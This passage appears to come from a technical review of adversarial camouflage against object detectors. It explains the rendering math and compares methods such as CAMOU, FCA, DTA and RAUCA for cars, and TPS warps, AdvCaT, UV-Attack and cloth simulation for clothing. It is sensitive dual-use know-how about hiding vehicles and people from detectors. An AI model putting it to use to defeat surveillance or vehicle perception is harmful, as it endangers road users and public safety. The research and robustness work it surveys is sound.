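Here $l_a$ is the strength of the ambient light, which arrives equally from everywhere, and $l_d$ is the strength of a lamp or sun shining from one direction. The product $n_d\cdot n$ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the direction the triangle faces. With an ambient light of 0.2, a lamp of 0.6 and an angle of 60 degrees, the factor is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, so the pixel's brightness is 0.3. For a colour picture, the program does this separately for red, green and blue.

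### The same steps in reverse

The reverse calculation starts with the gradient of the detector's loss for each pixel of the picture. Suppose this gradient is 2 for the pixel on the door, which means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.02. The chain rule multiplies the effects of the successive steps. For a texture point $t_k$ with interpolation weight $w_k$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t_k}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial t_k}=2\times0.5\times w_k=w_k$$

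so the four points receive gradients of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To lower the loss, the optimizer darkens each point in proportion to its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the four brightnesses become 0.76, 0.57, 0.38 and 0.19. The pixel falls from 0.3 to 0.285, which should lower the loss by about 0.03.

Most texture points affect several pixels, and the program adds up their contributions. If a neighbouring pixel contributes −0.5 to the first point, its total becomes −0.1, and the optimizer brightens it slightly instead. Points on the far side of the car affect no pixels in this picture, so their gradient is zero. To correct every panel, the program must therefore render the car from many directions, which Expectation over Transformation (EoT) already does.

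When a car is far away, one pixel can cover hundreds of texture points, but plain bilinear interpolation uses only four of them, so the rest get no gradient from that pixel. The rendered colour may also be wrong, because a real camera averages the light from the whole area. Renderers can reduce this error by averaging the texture before they sample it.

### Why paint is easier to optimize than shape

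If the car's shape, the camera and the light stay fixed, so do all the weights and shading factors, and the whole picture is a linear function of the texture:

$$I=A\,T+c$$

where $T$ lists the brightnesses of all the texture points and $c$ contains the background. Each row of the matrix $A$ belongs to one pixel. For the pixel on the door, it contains 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 (the four weights times the shading) and zeros everywhere else. A half-and-half blend of two textures therefore gives a half-and-half blend of the two pictures. The reverse calculation uses the same numbers with rows and columns swapped:

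$$\nabla_T L=A^{\top}\,\nabla_I L$$

These gradients are exact for the rendered picture, but the detector isn't linear, so the optimizer can still settle on a mediocre texture. The formula assumes that the paint doesn't change the lighting. On a real car, a red door tints the light that reaches a white wing mirror, so the mirror's colour in the picture depends on the product of the two paint colours.

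Shape is harder because visibility changes abruptly at edges. As a triangle's corner moves towards a pixel just outside it, the pixel keeps the background's colour until the triangle's edge crosses the pixel's centre, then switches at once to the triangle's colour. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the gradient doesn't show that moving the corner further would help. *GenDR* (2022) notes that ordinary renderers are already differentiable almost everywhere, but this doesn't make their gradients useful.

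Designers who only repaint a car can ignore this problem, but it matters to anyone who also optimizes an object's shape or fits a 3D model to photographs. Clothing is an intermediate case because folds move the pattern, but a designer who samples the folds at random needs no gradient for them.

### How three renderers deal with edges

Kato and colleagues change only the reverse calculation, where they treat the pixel's colour as changing gradually as the corner moves. They keep the abrupt change in the picture itself because a gradual one would let the triangle's colour leak past its edges. If the background has a brightness of 0.2, the triangle 0.8, and the corner has to move 3 pixels before the edge reaches the pixel's centre, the gradient is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 per pixel of movement. The program uses this value only if brightening the pixel would lower the loss. Otherwise the gradient is zero,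 because moving a bright triangle over the pixel can't darken it.

The picture and its gradients then come from two different functions, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, warn can make the optimization behave unpredictably. Their renderer blurs the picture too, so that the gradients belong to the picture that the program actually draws. Each triangle $j$ gets a probability of covering pixel $i$:

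$$D_j^i=\text{sigmoid}\left(\pm\frac{d^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, and the sign is plus inside the triangle and minus outside. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability is 0.5 on the edge itself. At the usual setting of $\sigma=0.0001$, it is 0.73 at a distance of 0.01 inside the edge and 0.27 at the same distance outside.

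The pixel's colour is a weighted average over all the triangles and the background. Each triangle's weight is proportional to

$$D_j^i\,\exp\left(\frac{z_j}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $z_j$ is larger for nearer triangles. Even a triangle hidden behind another one gets a small weight and therefore a gradient, which it doesn't in Kato and colleagues' renderer. How small depends on $\gamma$. Suppose two triangles fully cover a pixel and their values of $z$ differ by 0.001. At the usual $\gamma$ of 0.0001, the hidden one contributes about 0.005% of the colour. At a $\gamma$ of 0.001 it contributes 27%, but the front of the car is then partly transparent. A designer of paint has little reason to accept that, because the detector would be responding to a see-through car.

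PyTorch3D, a free software library from Facebook's AI laboratory, lets a designer use either the abrupt version of rendering, in which only the nearest triangle counts, or a soft one like that of Liu and colleagues. Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D*, split the renderer into two parts. The rasterizer lists the nearest $K$ triangles for every pixel, with the barycentric coordinates and the distances to the edges. A separate program, the shader, uses this list to look up the texture, apply the light and blend the colours. Because the shader consists of ordinary PyTorch operations, the software works out its gradients automatically. Ravi and colleagues found that using only the nearest $K$ triangles saved computing time without harming the results when they reconstructed 3D shapes from pictures.

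For camouflage, how a renderer stores its texture matters more than how it handles edges. In Kato and colleagues' implementation, each triangle has its own small texture image, so there is no single flat image to print, and nothing makes the colours of neighbouring triangles match where they meet. PyTorch3D can pass gradients to one UV texture image for the whole car, and Lyu and colleagues say they chose it for CNCA for this reason.

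### CAMOU and its clone network

*CAMOU* (Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues, 2019), the first study of adversarial camouflage for vehicles, had no differentiable renderer. It used a simulator built on the Unreal game engine, which produces realistic pictures but no gradients. It also treated the detector as a black box, using only its scores.

An optimizer can estimate a gradient from the detector's scores alone. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the simplest method: raise and lower each number in the input slightly and compare the results. A mosaic of 16 by 16 coloured squares contains 768 numbers, so each estimate would need 1,536 pictures for each camera position. A texture 1,024 points square would need over six million. A differentiable renderer can handle detailed textures because it gets all these gradients from one forward and one backward calculation. Another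 way to estimate the gradient from scores is to change all the numbers at once in a random direction. This needs only two pictures per estimate, but the estimates are so noisy that the optimizer has to average many of them.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained a clone network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. As the review explains, it takes in the camouflage pattern, the background and the vehicle, and outputs a single number, its prediction of the detection score. It never draws the painted car. The method repeats four steps:

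1. The simulator applies each pattern in a growing collection to the car and films it from several camera positions, and the detector scores the pictures.
2. The clone network learns to predict those scores.
3. The optimizer uses the clone's gradients to find a pattern with a low predicted score, averaged over the camera positions.
4. The simulator and the detector test the new pattern, which joins the collection.

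At the end, the program keeps the pattern that had the lowest score in the real tests. In symbols, with $s$ for the real score, $g_\theta$ for the clone, $c$ for the pattern and $\varphi$ for the camera position, it alternates between

$$\min_\theta\sum_{c,\varphi}\ell\big(g_\theta(c,\varphi),\,s(c,\varphi)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\min_c\sum_{\varphi}g_\theta(c,\varphi)$$

where $\ell$ measures the prediction error.

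The alternation is necessary because a clone can predict scores well and still have useless gradients. An error of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, which could easily be much larger than the slope of the real score. The optimizer also tends to find patterns whose scores the clone greatly underestimates. Testing those patterns and adding them to the training data corrects these errors.

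Zhang and colleagues report that the learned camouflage hid vehicles "under many test cases" and carried over to other surroundings, vehicles and detectors. The team did not paint a real car, but according to the review, the camouflage fooled Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3 in the simulator, and in one picture the detector labelled the car a cake.

Later tests by other groups were less flattering. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, a method for covering whole vehicles, compared several camouflages on pictures from the CARLA simulator. They measured how often a detector correctly found the car at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

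| Camouflage | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 89.2% |
| CAMOU | 74.0% | 69.6% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| MeshAdv | 72.5% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 80.8% |
| FCA | 32.1% | 34.0% | 28.7% | 30.8% |

How much of the car the pattern covers and which loss the designer minimizes must account for a good deal of FCA's lead over CAMOU. FCA used a differentiable renderer, but so did MeshAdv, which on average lowered detection by only 14 points, the same as CAMOU. The table also lacks a random-pattern control, so part of CAMOU's 14 points may come simply from covering a car in coloured squares.

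Two papers from 2020 dropped the clone and searched for patterns directly in a simulator. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* enlarged and repeated a small mosaic and tried discrete changes to it, while *CCA* used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best patterns of each round and varies them. The game engine can include shadows, reflections and weather that a simple mesh renderer omits, but these methods can adjust only a few colours.

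### Pasting the car into a street

A mesh renderer draws a car on an empty background, so the designer has to put a street around it. In the FCA paper, Wang and colleagues start with a CARLA picture that already contains an ordinary car. A segmentation network, which decides what each pixel belongs to, marks the pixels of that car. The renderer then draws the camouflaged car from the same camera position, so that it fits the same outline, and the program combines the two pictures:

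$$I=m\cdot O+(1-m)\cdot B$$

Here $O$ is the rendered car, $B$ is the original picture, and the mask $m$ is 1 on the car and 0 elsewhere. The mask also multiplies the gradients during backpropagation, so only the car's pixels contribute to correcting the paint.

DAS, an earlier method, added the rendered car's pixels to the original picture without first removing the old car. Wang and colleagues say this made it hard for training to converge. One likely reason is that the sums can exceed the maximum brightness of 1. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 from the old car and 0.7 from the new one, the sum is 1.3. The software cuts this to 1, so small changes to the paint no longer affect that pixel.

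The mask handles a lamp-post in front of the car correctly if the segmentation network leaves the post out of the mask. If the mask is a pixel too small, a thin rim of the old paint remains around the new car. The detector could respond to this rim, which the optimizer cannot change.

The car's shadow on the road lies outside the mask, so it remains from the original picture. If the designer pastes a car or person into a scene that never contained one, this shadow is missing and the figure seems to float. Everything inside the mask is replaced along with the old car, including the shadow of a tree across the bonnet, the reflection of the sky in the doors and the orange tint of a low sun. The new car has only the renderer's own light, which casts no shadows in Kato and colleagues' formula.

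These omissions can weaken a pattern considerably. Suppose two neighbouring squares of paint have brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2. With a shading factor of 0.5, the renderer draws them at 0.4 and 0.1, a ratio of four. On a real door that also reflects some sky, adding 0.3 to both, they appear at 0.7 and 0.4, a ratio of less than two. In the shadow of a building, with a shading factor of 0.1 and no reflection, they would be 0.08 and 0.02. The ratio is still four, but the difference is so small that the camera's noise may hide it. Training only on the renderer's version does not favour patterns that also work in the other two conditions.

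Lyu and colleagues blame this for FCA's poor results in their own tests, which varied the sun's height and the fog. FCA lowered the average AP@0.5 across six detectors to 0.650, hardly better than the 0.678 of a random pattern. *DTA* (2022), which includes effects such as shadow and fog in its rendering, lowered it to 0.541. The explanation is plausible, but DTA, unlike FCA, also repeats a square pattern over the car, so the comparison can't separate the effect of lighting from that of the design. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) likewise attributes the weak real-world results of existing methods partly to training pictures that aren't realistic enough, but also to the lack of a proper way to transfer the camouflage to a real vehicle, which better lighting wouldn't fix.

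Differentiable ray tracers, which can follow light as it bounces between surfaces, produce more realistic pictures but need more computing power, as Ravi and colleagues note. Fang and colleagues avoid pasting by repainting the vehicle within its original photograph. Most other recent work on vehicles keeps the 3D model and either trains a second network to restore the scene's lighting on the car or replaces the mesh with 3D Gaussian splatting.

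## How bending and moving cloth is modelled

A renderer can work out where each point of a car's paint appears from the camera's position alone, because the car keeps its shape. But a shirt changes shape as its wearer walks, so the detector receives a bent and partly hidden version of the print.

Folds disrupt the printed pattern most obviously. A fold 2 centimetres deep, pressed flat against the shirt, hides 4 centimetres of the print, brings together two parts that were 4 centimetres apart, and casts a shadow. Knitted cotton stretches across the shoulders and hangs loose at the waist, so the same shape in the pattern can be wide in one place and narrow in another. Swinging arms cover the print over the ribs, and thighs hide the bottom of the shirt when the wearer sits.

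A sleeve moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 centimetres during a 1/50-second exposure, which blurs any detail smaller than that. Loose cloth also lags behind the body, so its shape depends on the wearer's recent movements as well as the current pose.

### The thin plate spline

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, imitated wrinkles with a thin plate spline (TPS). This is a smooth warp that moves chosen control points to given places and bends everything between them as little as possible. A pixel at position $p=(x,y)$ moves by

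$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1x+a_2y+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(\lVert p-p_i\rVert),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

where the $p_i$ are the $n$ control points. The program uses the formula twice, with different coefficients, for the horizontal and the vertical movement. The three $a$ coefficients describe an affine change, meaning any mixture of shifting, turning, stretching and shearing the whole print. The $c_i$ add the bending. To find the coefficients, the program solves $n+3$ linear equations. There is one for each control point, which has to end up in the right place, and three that make the $c_i$, the $c_ix_i$ and the $c_iy_i$ each add up to zero.

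For example, suppose the top-left and bottom-right corners of a square of cloth 20 centimetres wide move 2 centimetres to the right, and the other two corners move 2 centimetres to the left. No affine change can do this. Solving the equations gives zero for all three $a$ coefficients, so the whole movement comes from the bending terms. The middle of the square does not move, and a point on the edge 5 centimetres from a corner moves 1.1 centimetres in the same direction as that corner.

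### A checkerboard on a moving wearer

Random control points might produce warps that don't occur in real shirts, so Xu and colleagues measured how a real shirt deforms. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and recorded 40 clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long, of people walking in it. Camera-calibration software located the corners of the squares, up to 128 (8 × 16) per frame.

The software sometimes misses corners, so it may not find the same points in two frames. Xu and colleagues marked four corners of the printed area by hand and used them to line up the two frames in perspective. The program then paired each point with the nearest one in the other frame, if it was close enough, and fitted a TPS to the pairs. During training, it applied these warps to the adversarial pattern, along with the usual random changes of size, brightness and blur.

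They compared their shirt with one designed the same way without the TPS, and with a patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues, who had designed theirs for a stiff piece of cardboard. In the digital test, a program pasted the patterns onto new checkerboard videos. In the filmed test, people wore printed shirts. These are the success rates:

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
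|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch designed for cardboard | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New pattern without TPS | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New pattern with TPS | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The TPS accounts for about half (20 of 39 points) of the usually cited rise in success rate from 18% to 57%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the way Xu and colleagues predicted how colours would look on cloth. They counted a person as detected only at a confidence of 0.7 or more, which makes evasion easier, but at that threshold both detectors still found over 97% of people in normal clothes.

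The TPS helped more in some poses than in others. It raised the success rate from 27% to 53% for a crouching wearer and from 52% to 63% for one running on the spot, but only from 26% to 32% for one sitting. Xu and colleagues attributed the poor result for sitting to more of the print being hidden. The shirt worked only within about 20 degrees of the front, because its pattern covered only the chest.

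A more basic limitation of a TPS is that it can't reproduce a fold, which hides a strip of the print. The warp maps each pixel in the picture to a position on the print, and neighbouring pixels always get neighbouring positions, so it can squeeze the strip until it is very narrow but can't skip it. It also doesn't produce the fold's shadow.

### Two maps of the same shirt

For AdvCaT, Hu and colleagues had to warp a whole outfit so that it looked right from every side. The UV map, the obvious place to apply a warp, is in their case the sewing pattern. They call this map a geometrically plausible projection (GeoProj) because distances within each piece match those on the finished garment. But it separates points that touch on the shirt, such as the bottom-left corner of the front and the bottom-right corner of the back, which meet at a seam but are far apart on the map.

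Suppose a tug moves the cloth 3 centimetres sideways at a spot on the front, 1 centimetre from the side seam. The camera should now record cloth from 2 centimetres inside the back piece. A warp applied to the sewing pattern instead lands 2 centimetres outside the front piece, where there is no cloth. In Hu and colleagues' illustration, even a mild shear put black background on the front of the shirt and orange cloth from the back onto the sleeves.

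They therefore made a second map with the seams closed, the topologically plausible projection, or TopoProj. A procedure called "Zipping" starts from the sewing pattern and slowly pulls each pair of matching edge points together. The triangles of the mesh resist like springs, which spreads the distortion over the whole map, and the program limits each step so that no triangle turns inside out. In the result, points that touch on the shirt also touch on the map, but the distances are wrong. A tailor couldn't cut a shirt from it, so Hu and colleagues use it only to work out the warp. For every pixel, the program takes five steps:

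1. It finds the point A on the sewing pattern that would normally appear at that pixel, as a triangle and three barycentric weights.
2. It uses the same triangle and weights to find the matching point B on the zipped map.
3. It moves B to a new point C with a TPS whose control points have shifted at random.
4. It finds the triangle that contains C, which may be a different one, and works out C's weights within it.
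5. It uses that triangle and those weights to find the matching point D on the sewing pattern, and gives the pixel the colour at D.

In the tug example, A is on the front piece and D is on the back piece. The colours stay on the sewing pattern throughout, so the optimized image is ready to print.

These five steps slide the print over the body without changing the body's shape. A second warp, a 3D thin-plate spline (TPS), moves the mesh vertices and so changes the outline of the person and the clothes.

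In rendered tests against Faster R-CNN, a pattern trained without either warp lost much of its effect as the deformations grew. Training with the 3D warp alone helped somewhat. Training with the two-map warp alone kept the success rate high even under the strongest deformations, and adding the 3D warp raised it slightly. However, the tests used the same two kinds of deformation as the training, which favoured the patterns trained with them.

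The test on real clothes doesn't have this weakness. In footage of people turning on the spot, the garment trained with both warps evaded Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of frames, the one trained without them in 19.27%, and random camouflage in 0.00%. Hu and colleagues made no garments with only one of the two warps, so it isn't known whether the two-map warp also accounted for most of the improvement on real cloth.

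### Creases in DAP

Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, modelled creases directly, for a natural-looking patch on the front of a T-shirt. For each crease, their program picks a random point on the patch and a short arrow $v$ for the crease's direction. It then moves every pixel by

$$v\left(1-\frac{d^2}{w^2+h^2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the pixel's distance from the line of the crease, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the patch. (They write $d$ in terms of an angle, which comes to the same thing.)

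If a crease runs straight down the middle of a square patch, $d$ is at most half the width, so the edges move 87.5% as far as the centre. Every pixel also moves parallel to the crease, so the formula as written slides the cloth gently along a line, although Guesmi and colleagues describe it as compressing the pixels. A real crease mainly draws the cloth on its two sides together, which this formula does not do.

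Guesmi and colleagues compared DAP with NatPatch on photographs, with and without distortions, by measuring the detector's average precision, which is lower when the attack is stronger. Against YOLOv3-tiny, a small version of YOLOv3, the distortions raised average precision from 6.5% to 15.4% for DAP and from 10.0% to 69.2% for NatPatch. But DAP had trained on distortions of this kind and NatPatch had not. When they trained a generator like NatPatch's on noise, rotation and creases, average precision was between 22% and 30%, depending on how natural the patch had to look. So most of NatPatch's loss of strength probably came from its training rather than from lacking something specific to DAP.

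Guesmi and colleagues report that DAP evaded the same detector 65% of the time on film. The test was small, with one video for each of the two shirts and a participant about three metres from the camera who deliberately wrinkled the print. The researchers also report a "true positive rate" of 92%, but this is the share of missed frames in which the patch was visible, so it would be high for any shirt whose patch was visible most of the time.

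### UV-Attack's moving person

Li, Liang and Xiao (2025), in *UV-Attack*, argue that a TPS can imitate only minor distortions of the cloth, not the effect of different poses. They replaced the stiff 3D figure with a dynamic neural radiance field (NeRF). A NeRF is a network that gives the colour and density at any point in space, and the program draws each pixel by adding up the colours along a ray from the camera. The dynamic version learns from a short video of the wearer and can then draw that person in new poses.

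A NeRF normally stores colours in its network's weights, which makes it slow to change a shirt. Li and colleagues adapted a version that outputs a body part and UV coordinates for each pixel, then looks up the colour in a separate texture. Their program renders a person in new clothes in less than half a second, while the other dynamic NeRFs they tried took 15 minutes to 5 hours.

A pose is a list of joint angles for a standard model of the human body. Li and colleagues collected poses from the wearer's video and a public dataset, fitted a probability distribution to them, and drew new poses from it during training. The optimizer therefore lowers the detector's average confidence over poses as well as viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds. They still used a thin-plate spline (TPS) to model small distortions of the cloth.

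For the test, they drew 1,000 further poses and applied the textures to five people. These are the success rates against Fast R-CNN, the forerunner of Faster R-CNN, at an IoU threshold of 0.1:

| Texture | Poses used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCaT | One | 25.5% |
| UV-Attack's image generator | One | 25.4% |
| UV-Attack | Taken from a video | 82.5% |
| UV-Attack | Drawn from the distribution | 85.8% |

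(At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the figures for the full method and AdvCaT are 92.75% and 28.5%.)

The method in the second row uses the same kind of image generator as UV-Attack but only one pose, and it does no better than AdvCaT. Training on many poses therefore accounts for nearly all of UV-Attack's lead. Poses from a video worked almost as well as newly sampled ones, so a designer may not need a probability distribution of poses.

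Li and colleagues also ran a test without changing the pose, in which AdvCaT scored 97.2%. They had trained this version of AdvCaT themselves, on their own model of a person, so its fall to 25.5% when the pose changed may not apply exactly to the original. The test poses were new, but they came from the same distribution as UV-Attack's training poses, and a pose outside it, such as a cartwheel, would be a harder test.

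Extending the texture from the upper body to the arms and thighs raised the success rate from 23% to 84%. Adding only the arms raised it to 47%, and adding only the thighs raised it to 56%. An arm in front of the chest hides part of the pattern, but if the sleeve has the same pattern, the camera still records adversarial cloth there.

Li and colleagues then had long-sleeved tops and trousers made. They report a success rate of 85% when the wearers moved freely, compared with 25% for AdvCaT.

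### Cloth that moves by itself

UV-Attack's model calculates the shape of the clothes from the current pose alone, so a coat would hang the same way whether the wearer had been standing still or had just spun round. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using HOOD, a neural network trained to imitate the physics of clothing, to calculate each new shape of the shirt and trousers from the previous one. Their simulated person walks for 109 frames. The program fixes the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband to the body so that the clothes don't drift, and treats the hat as a rigid dome.

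Each training sequence uses a different fabric. Bending stiffness varies by a factor of about 20,000 and density by a factor of 16, so the fabrics range from light and soft to heavy and stiff.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the loss so that the worst frames count most. Frame $t$, in which the detector's confidence is $L_t$, gets the weight

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\gamma L_t}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma L_k}}$$

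with $\gamma=2$. In a sequence of two frames with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the frame with the higher confidence gets 83% of the weight. The optimizer therefore gains more from hiding the wearer in a bad frame than from improving a good one.

To see how much the cloth simulation and the hat contributed, they removed each in turn:

| Version | Rendered frames evaded | Rendered videos with no detection | Filmed frames evaded | Filmed videos with no detection |
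|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7% | 73.6% | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without cloth simulation | 58.3% | 13.9% | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Without the hat's texture | 70.9% | 22.2% | 61.7% | 12.5% |

Removing the cloth simulation weakened the camouflage the most. Its effectiveness on real garments fell by 30 points, and almost no one stayed undetected for a whole video. The hat mattered nearly as much in the videos, although it doesn't bend.

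The kind of fabric hardly mattered. In renderings of denim, cotton and chiffon T-shirts, the new texture scored 91.0%, 90.1% and 92.2%. None of the four older patterns varied by more than about four points, and AdvCaT stayed between 38.6% and 39.7%. These figures don't support Zhou and colleagues' claim that the older methods lost a substantial amount of their effect when the material changed. It seems important to simulate moving cloth, but much less important to simulate the exact fabric.

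### Random warps or a simulator?

A simulator is slower and harder to set up than a random warp, so a designer would want to use one only where a warp won't do. The simplest method that can produce each change is roughly this:

| Change | Simplest method that can produce it |
|---|---|
| The print slides or stretches over the body | A random 2D warp on a map with closed seams |
| The outline of the clothes changes slightly | A random 3D warp of the mesh |
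| An arm covers the chest, or the wearer crouches | A body model with movable joints |
| A fold hides a strip of the print | A mesh with real folds in it |
| A loose shirt swings after a turn | A cloth simulation through time |
| Movement blurs the picture | An average of several successive renderings |

Folds can be modelled without a simulator in the training loop. A designer could prepare a few hundred 3D shirt models with different folds in advance, by simulating cloth or scanning real shirts, and draw from them at random during training. Motion blur, which FAB-Attack (2025) models along with the fabric, doesn't require a simulator in the loop either.

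Making the random warps stronger isn't a good substitute. Most woven cloth bends easily but barely stretches, whereas a TPS with large random movements stretches the print like rubber. Much of the optimization would then go toward shapes that no shirt takes.

Random warps seem to be good enough for someone who stands upright and turns round, judging by AdvCaT's 86%. UV-Attack's results strongly support training on many poses for someone who crouches or waves their arms. The evidence for simulating the cloth itself is weaker, because Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with no simulator, not with AdvCaT's warps, which take much less computation. AdvCaT scored only 41% in their rendered tests, but it had not been trained for cameras looking down from 40 to 70 degrees. A fair test would train the same camouflage pattern once with random warps on a walking figure and once with simulated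 cloth, then film both garments on the same people.

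## Renderers that model light, weather and real scenes

A plain mesh renderer like FCA's leaves out cast shadows, reflections and fog. Outdoors, light and weather change the brightness $t$ of a painted spot in roughly two ways:

$$I=a\,t+b$$

Here $a$ is the share of the paint's brightness that reaches the camera, and $b$ is light that arrives without touching the paint's pigment, such as light scattered by fog or a reflection of the sky. Fog weakens the contrast in a pattern, as do reflections and deep shade. Patches with brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2 differ by 0.30 under plain shading with $a=0.5$, but by only 0.09 in fog with $a=0.15$. The fog's $b$ brightens both patches equally, so it doesn't change the difference. A shadow can also add an edge. If a lamp-post's shadow lowers $a$ from 0.5 to 0.1 on part of the brighter patch, that part drops from 0.40 to 0.08. The difference across the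 shadow's edge is then 0.32, slightly more than the 0.30 between the two patches. A low sun changes the colours, because $a$ is then smaller for blue than for red. A blue patch and an olive one might differ by 0.6 in blue under white light, but by only 0.18 if the evening sun supplies 30% as much blue.

Many designers randomly brighten or darken the finished picture, which changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount everywhere. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* criticizes this method because it ignores how light interacts with the object's shape. For example, the method can't darken only the side of a car that faces away from the sun.

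### DTA repaints a simulated car

In *DTA*, Suryanto and colleagues take the lighting from the CARLA simulator. CARLA renders a car in a single colour, with its shadows and reflections, and a neural network predicts how the same image would look with different paint.

The network takes the single-colour picture and outputs four maps, each with a red, green and blue value for every pixel. These maps are then combined with the new paint through addition, subtraction and multiplication. The network never receives the new paint as input, which keeps it from memorizing particular textures.

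To train the network, Suryanto and colleagues photographed a simulated Toyota at 75 places, from eight directions and in 50 flat colours, for a total of 30,000 pictures. The network learns to turn a picture of the car in one colour into the same picture in another. Flat colours are enough because a pixel's brightness depends almost entirely on the paint at that spot. The exception is light that bounces between panels. Because the whole car is a single colour in each training picture, the network renders a red spot as if all the panels around it were red too.

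During the attack, the network and the reference pictures stay fixed. The gradients pass from the detector through the simple arithmetic to the paint, then to a tile of 16 by 16 coloured squares. The program places the tile on the car by shifting, enlarging and tilting it to suit the camera's direction and repeating it across the picture. This method treats the car as nearly flat, and Suryanto and colleagues acknowledge that it can misplace the pattern on complicated shapes. They compensate by randomly varying the pattern's position, size and angle.

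They tested the result at 200 places in four other simulated towns, from 5 to 15 metres away and with the camera 0, 15 or 30 degrees above the horizontal. All the training pictures came from 5 metres and 15 degrees. These are the AP@0.5 values:

| Texture | EfficientDet-D0 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Random pattern | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| CAMOU | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Search in CARLA without gradients | 0.46 | 0.77 |
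| DTA | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Covering the car in any busy pattern produces more than half of DTA's effect against EfficientDet-D0. Using gradients improved on the earlier search by only 0.01 against YOLOv4. Neither result shows how much the realistic lighting contributed, because the rival methods also used a realistic simulator.

### RAUCA splits the picture and puts it back together

*RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of the lighting. This group also made CNCA, and is not the Zhou and colleagues who simulated walking outfits. They object that DTA's projection places the pattern slightly differently during design than on the finished car. RAUCA therefore uses Kato and colleagues' mesh renderer to place the texture exactly, and a neural network only for the light.

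The program starts with a CARLA picture $I_{\text{in}}$ of a white car and a mask $M$ that is 0 on the car and 1 elsewhere, the reverse of FCA's mask. It splits the picture into the car and the street:

$$X_{\text{ref}}=I_{\text{in}}\cdot(1-M),\qquad B=I_{\text{in}}\cdot M$$

The mesh renderer draws the same car with the new texture and plain shading, which gives $X_{\text{nr}}$. The Environment Feature Extractor, a neural network, looks only at the white car and outputs two maps, $E_1$ and $E_2$. The program multiplies the plain rendering by one map, adds the other, and puts the car back into the street:

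$$X_{\text{ren}}=E_1\cdot X_{\text{nr}}+E_2,\qquad I_{\text{out}}=X_{\text{ren}}+B$$

The two maps correspond to $a$ and $b$ above, with a separate value for each pixel. A white car alone doesn't determine them, because a pixel with a brightness of 0.7 could be well-lit paint in clear air, or dimmer paint at 0.3 behind fog that adds 0.4. During training, the network also has to reproduce the car in eight other colours, including black. Since a black car in fog still looks pale, this teaches the network to tell the two cases apart.

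The mesh, the camera positions, the white-car pictures and the trained network stay fixed during the attack. The maps don't depend on the texture $T$, so the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_{\text{out}}}\cdot E_1\cdot\frac{\partial X_{\text{nr}}}{\partial T}$$

In dense fog $E_1$ is small, so a foggy picture changes the paint only slightly. The loss, $-\log(1-s)$, partly counteracts this, where $s$ is the detection score (the confidence multiplied by the overlap with the true box). Its slope is 10 at a score of 0.9 and 1.1 at 0.1, so pictures in which the detector still finds the car affect the paint most.

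Zhou and colleagues trained the network on 69,120 pictures in 16 kinds of weather, combining four heights of the sun with four densities of fog. A distant car fills only a small part of the picture, so they divided the error by the share of the picture that the car covers. This lowered the average error on the car from 6.8 to 5.2 at 20 metres and from 7.2 to 6.5 at 5 metres, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

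They then designed textures with and without the lighting network, and with one kind of weather or all 16. These are the AP@0.5 values for YOLOv3:

| Training pictures | Plain mesh renderer | With the lighting network |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 kinds of weather | 0.64 | 0.30 |

In their main test, a random pattern scored 0.62, so optimizing the texture with plain shading gave practically no improvement. Adding varied weather to the plain renderer made the texture slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a car rendered with its own separate lighting looks less realistic in front of a foggy street than in front of a clear one. Varied weather helps only if the renderer also applies it to the car.

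### Weather that was missing from the training

Zhou and colleagues also tested the textures in 16 new conditions, including rain, sunsets and a dust storm. The values below are averages over their six detectors:

| Texture | Weather used in training | New weather |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Random pattern | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| FCA | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DTA | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| ACTIVE | 0.49 | 0.52 |
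| RAUCA | 0.41 | 0.40 |

RAUCA remained effective, but the new weather was probably milder, since the detectors also found the plain car more easily. Against YOLOv3, the detector Zhou and colleagues designed it for, RAUCA's score rose from 0.30 to 0.37. It performed best at most camera positions and in most kinds of weather.

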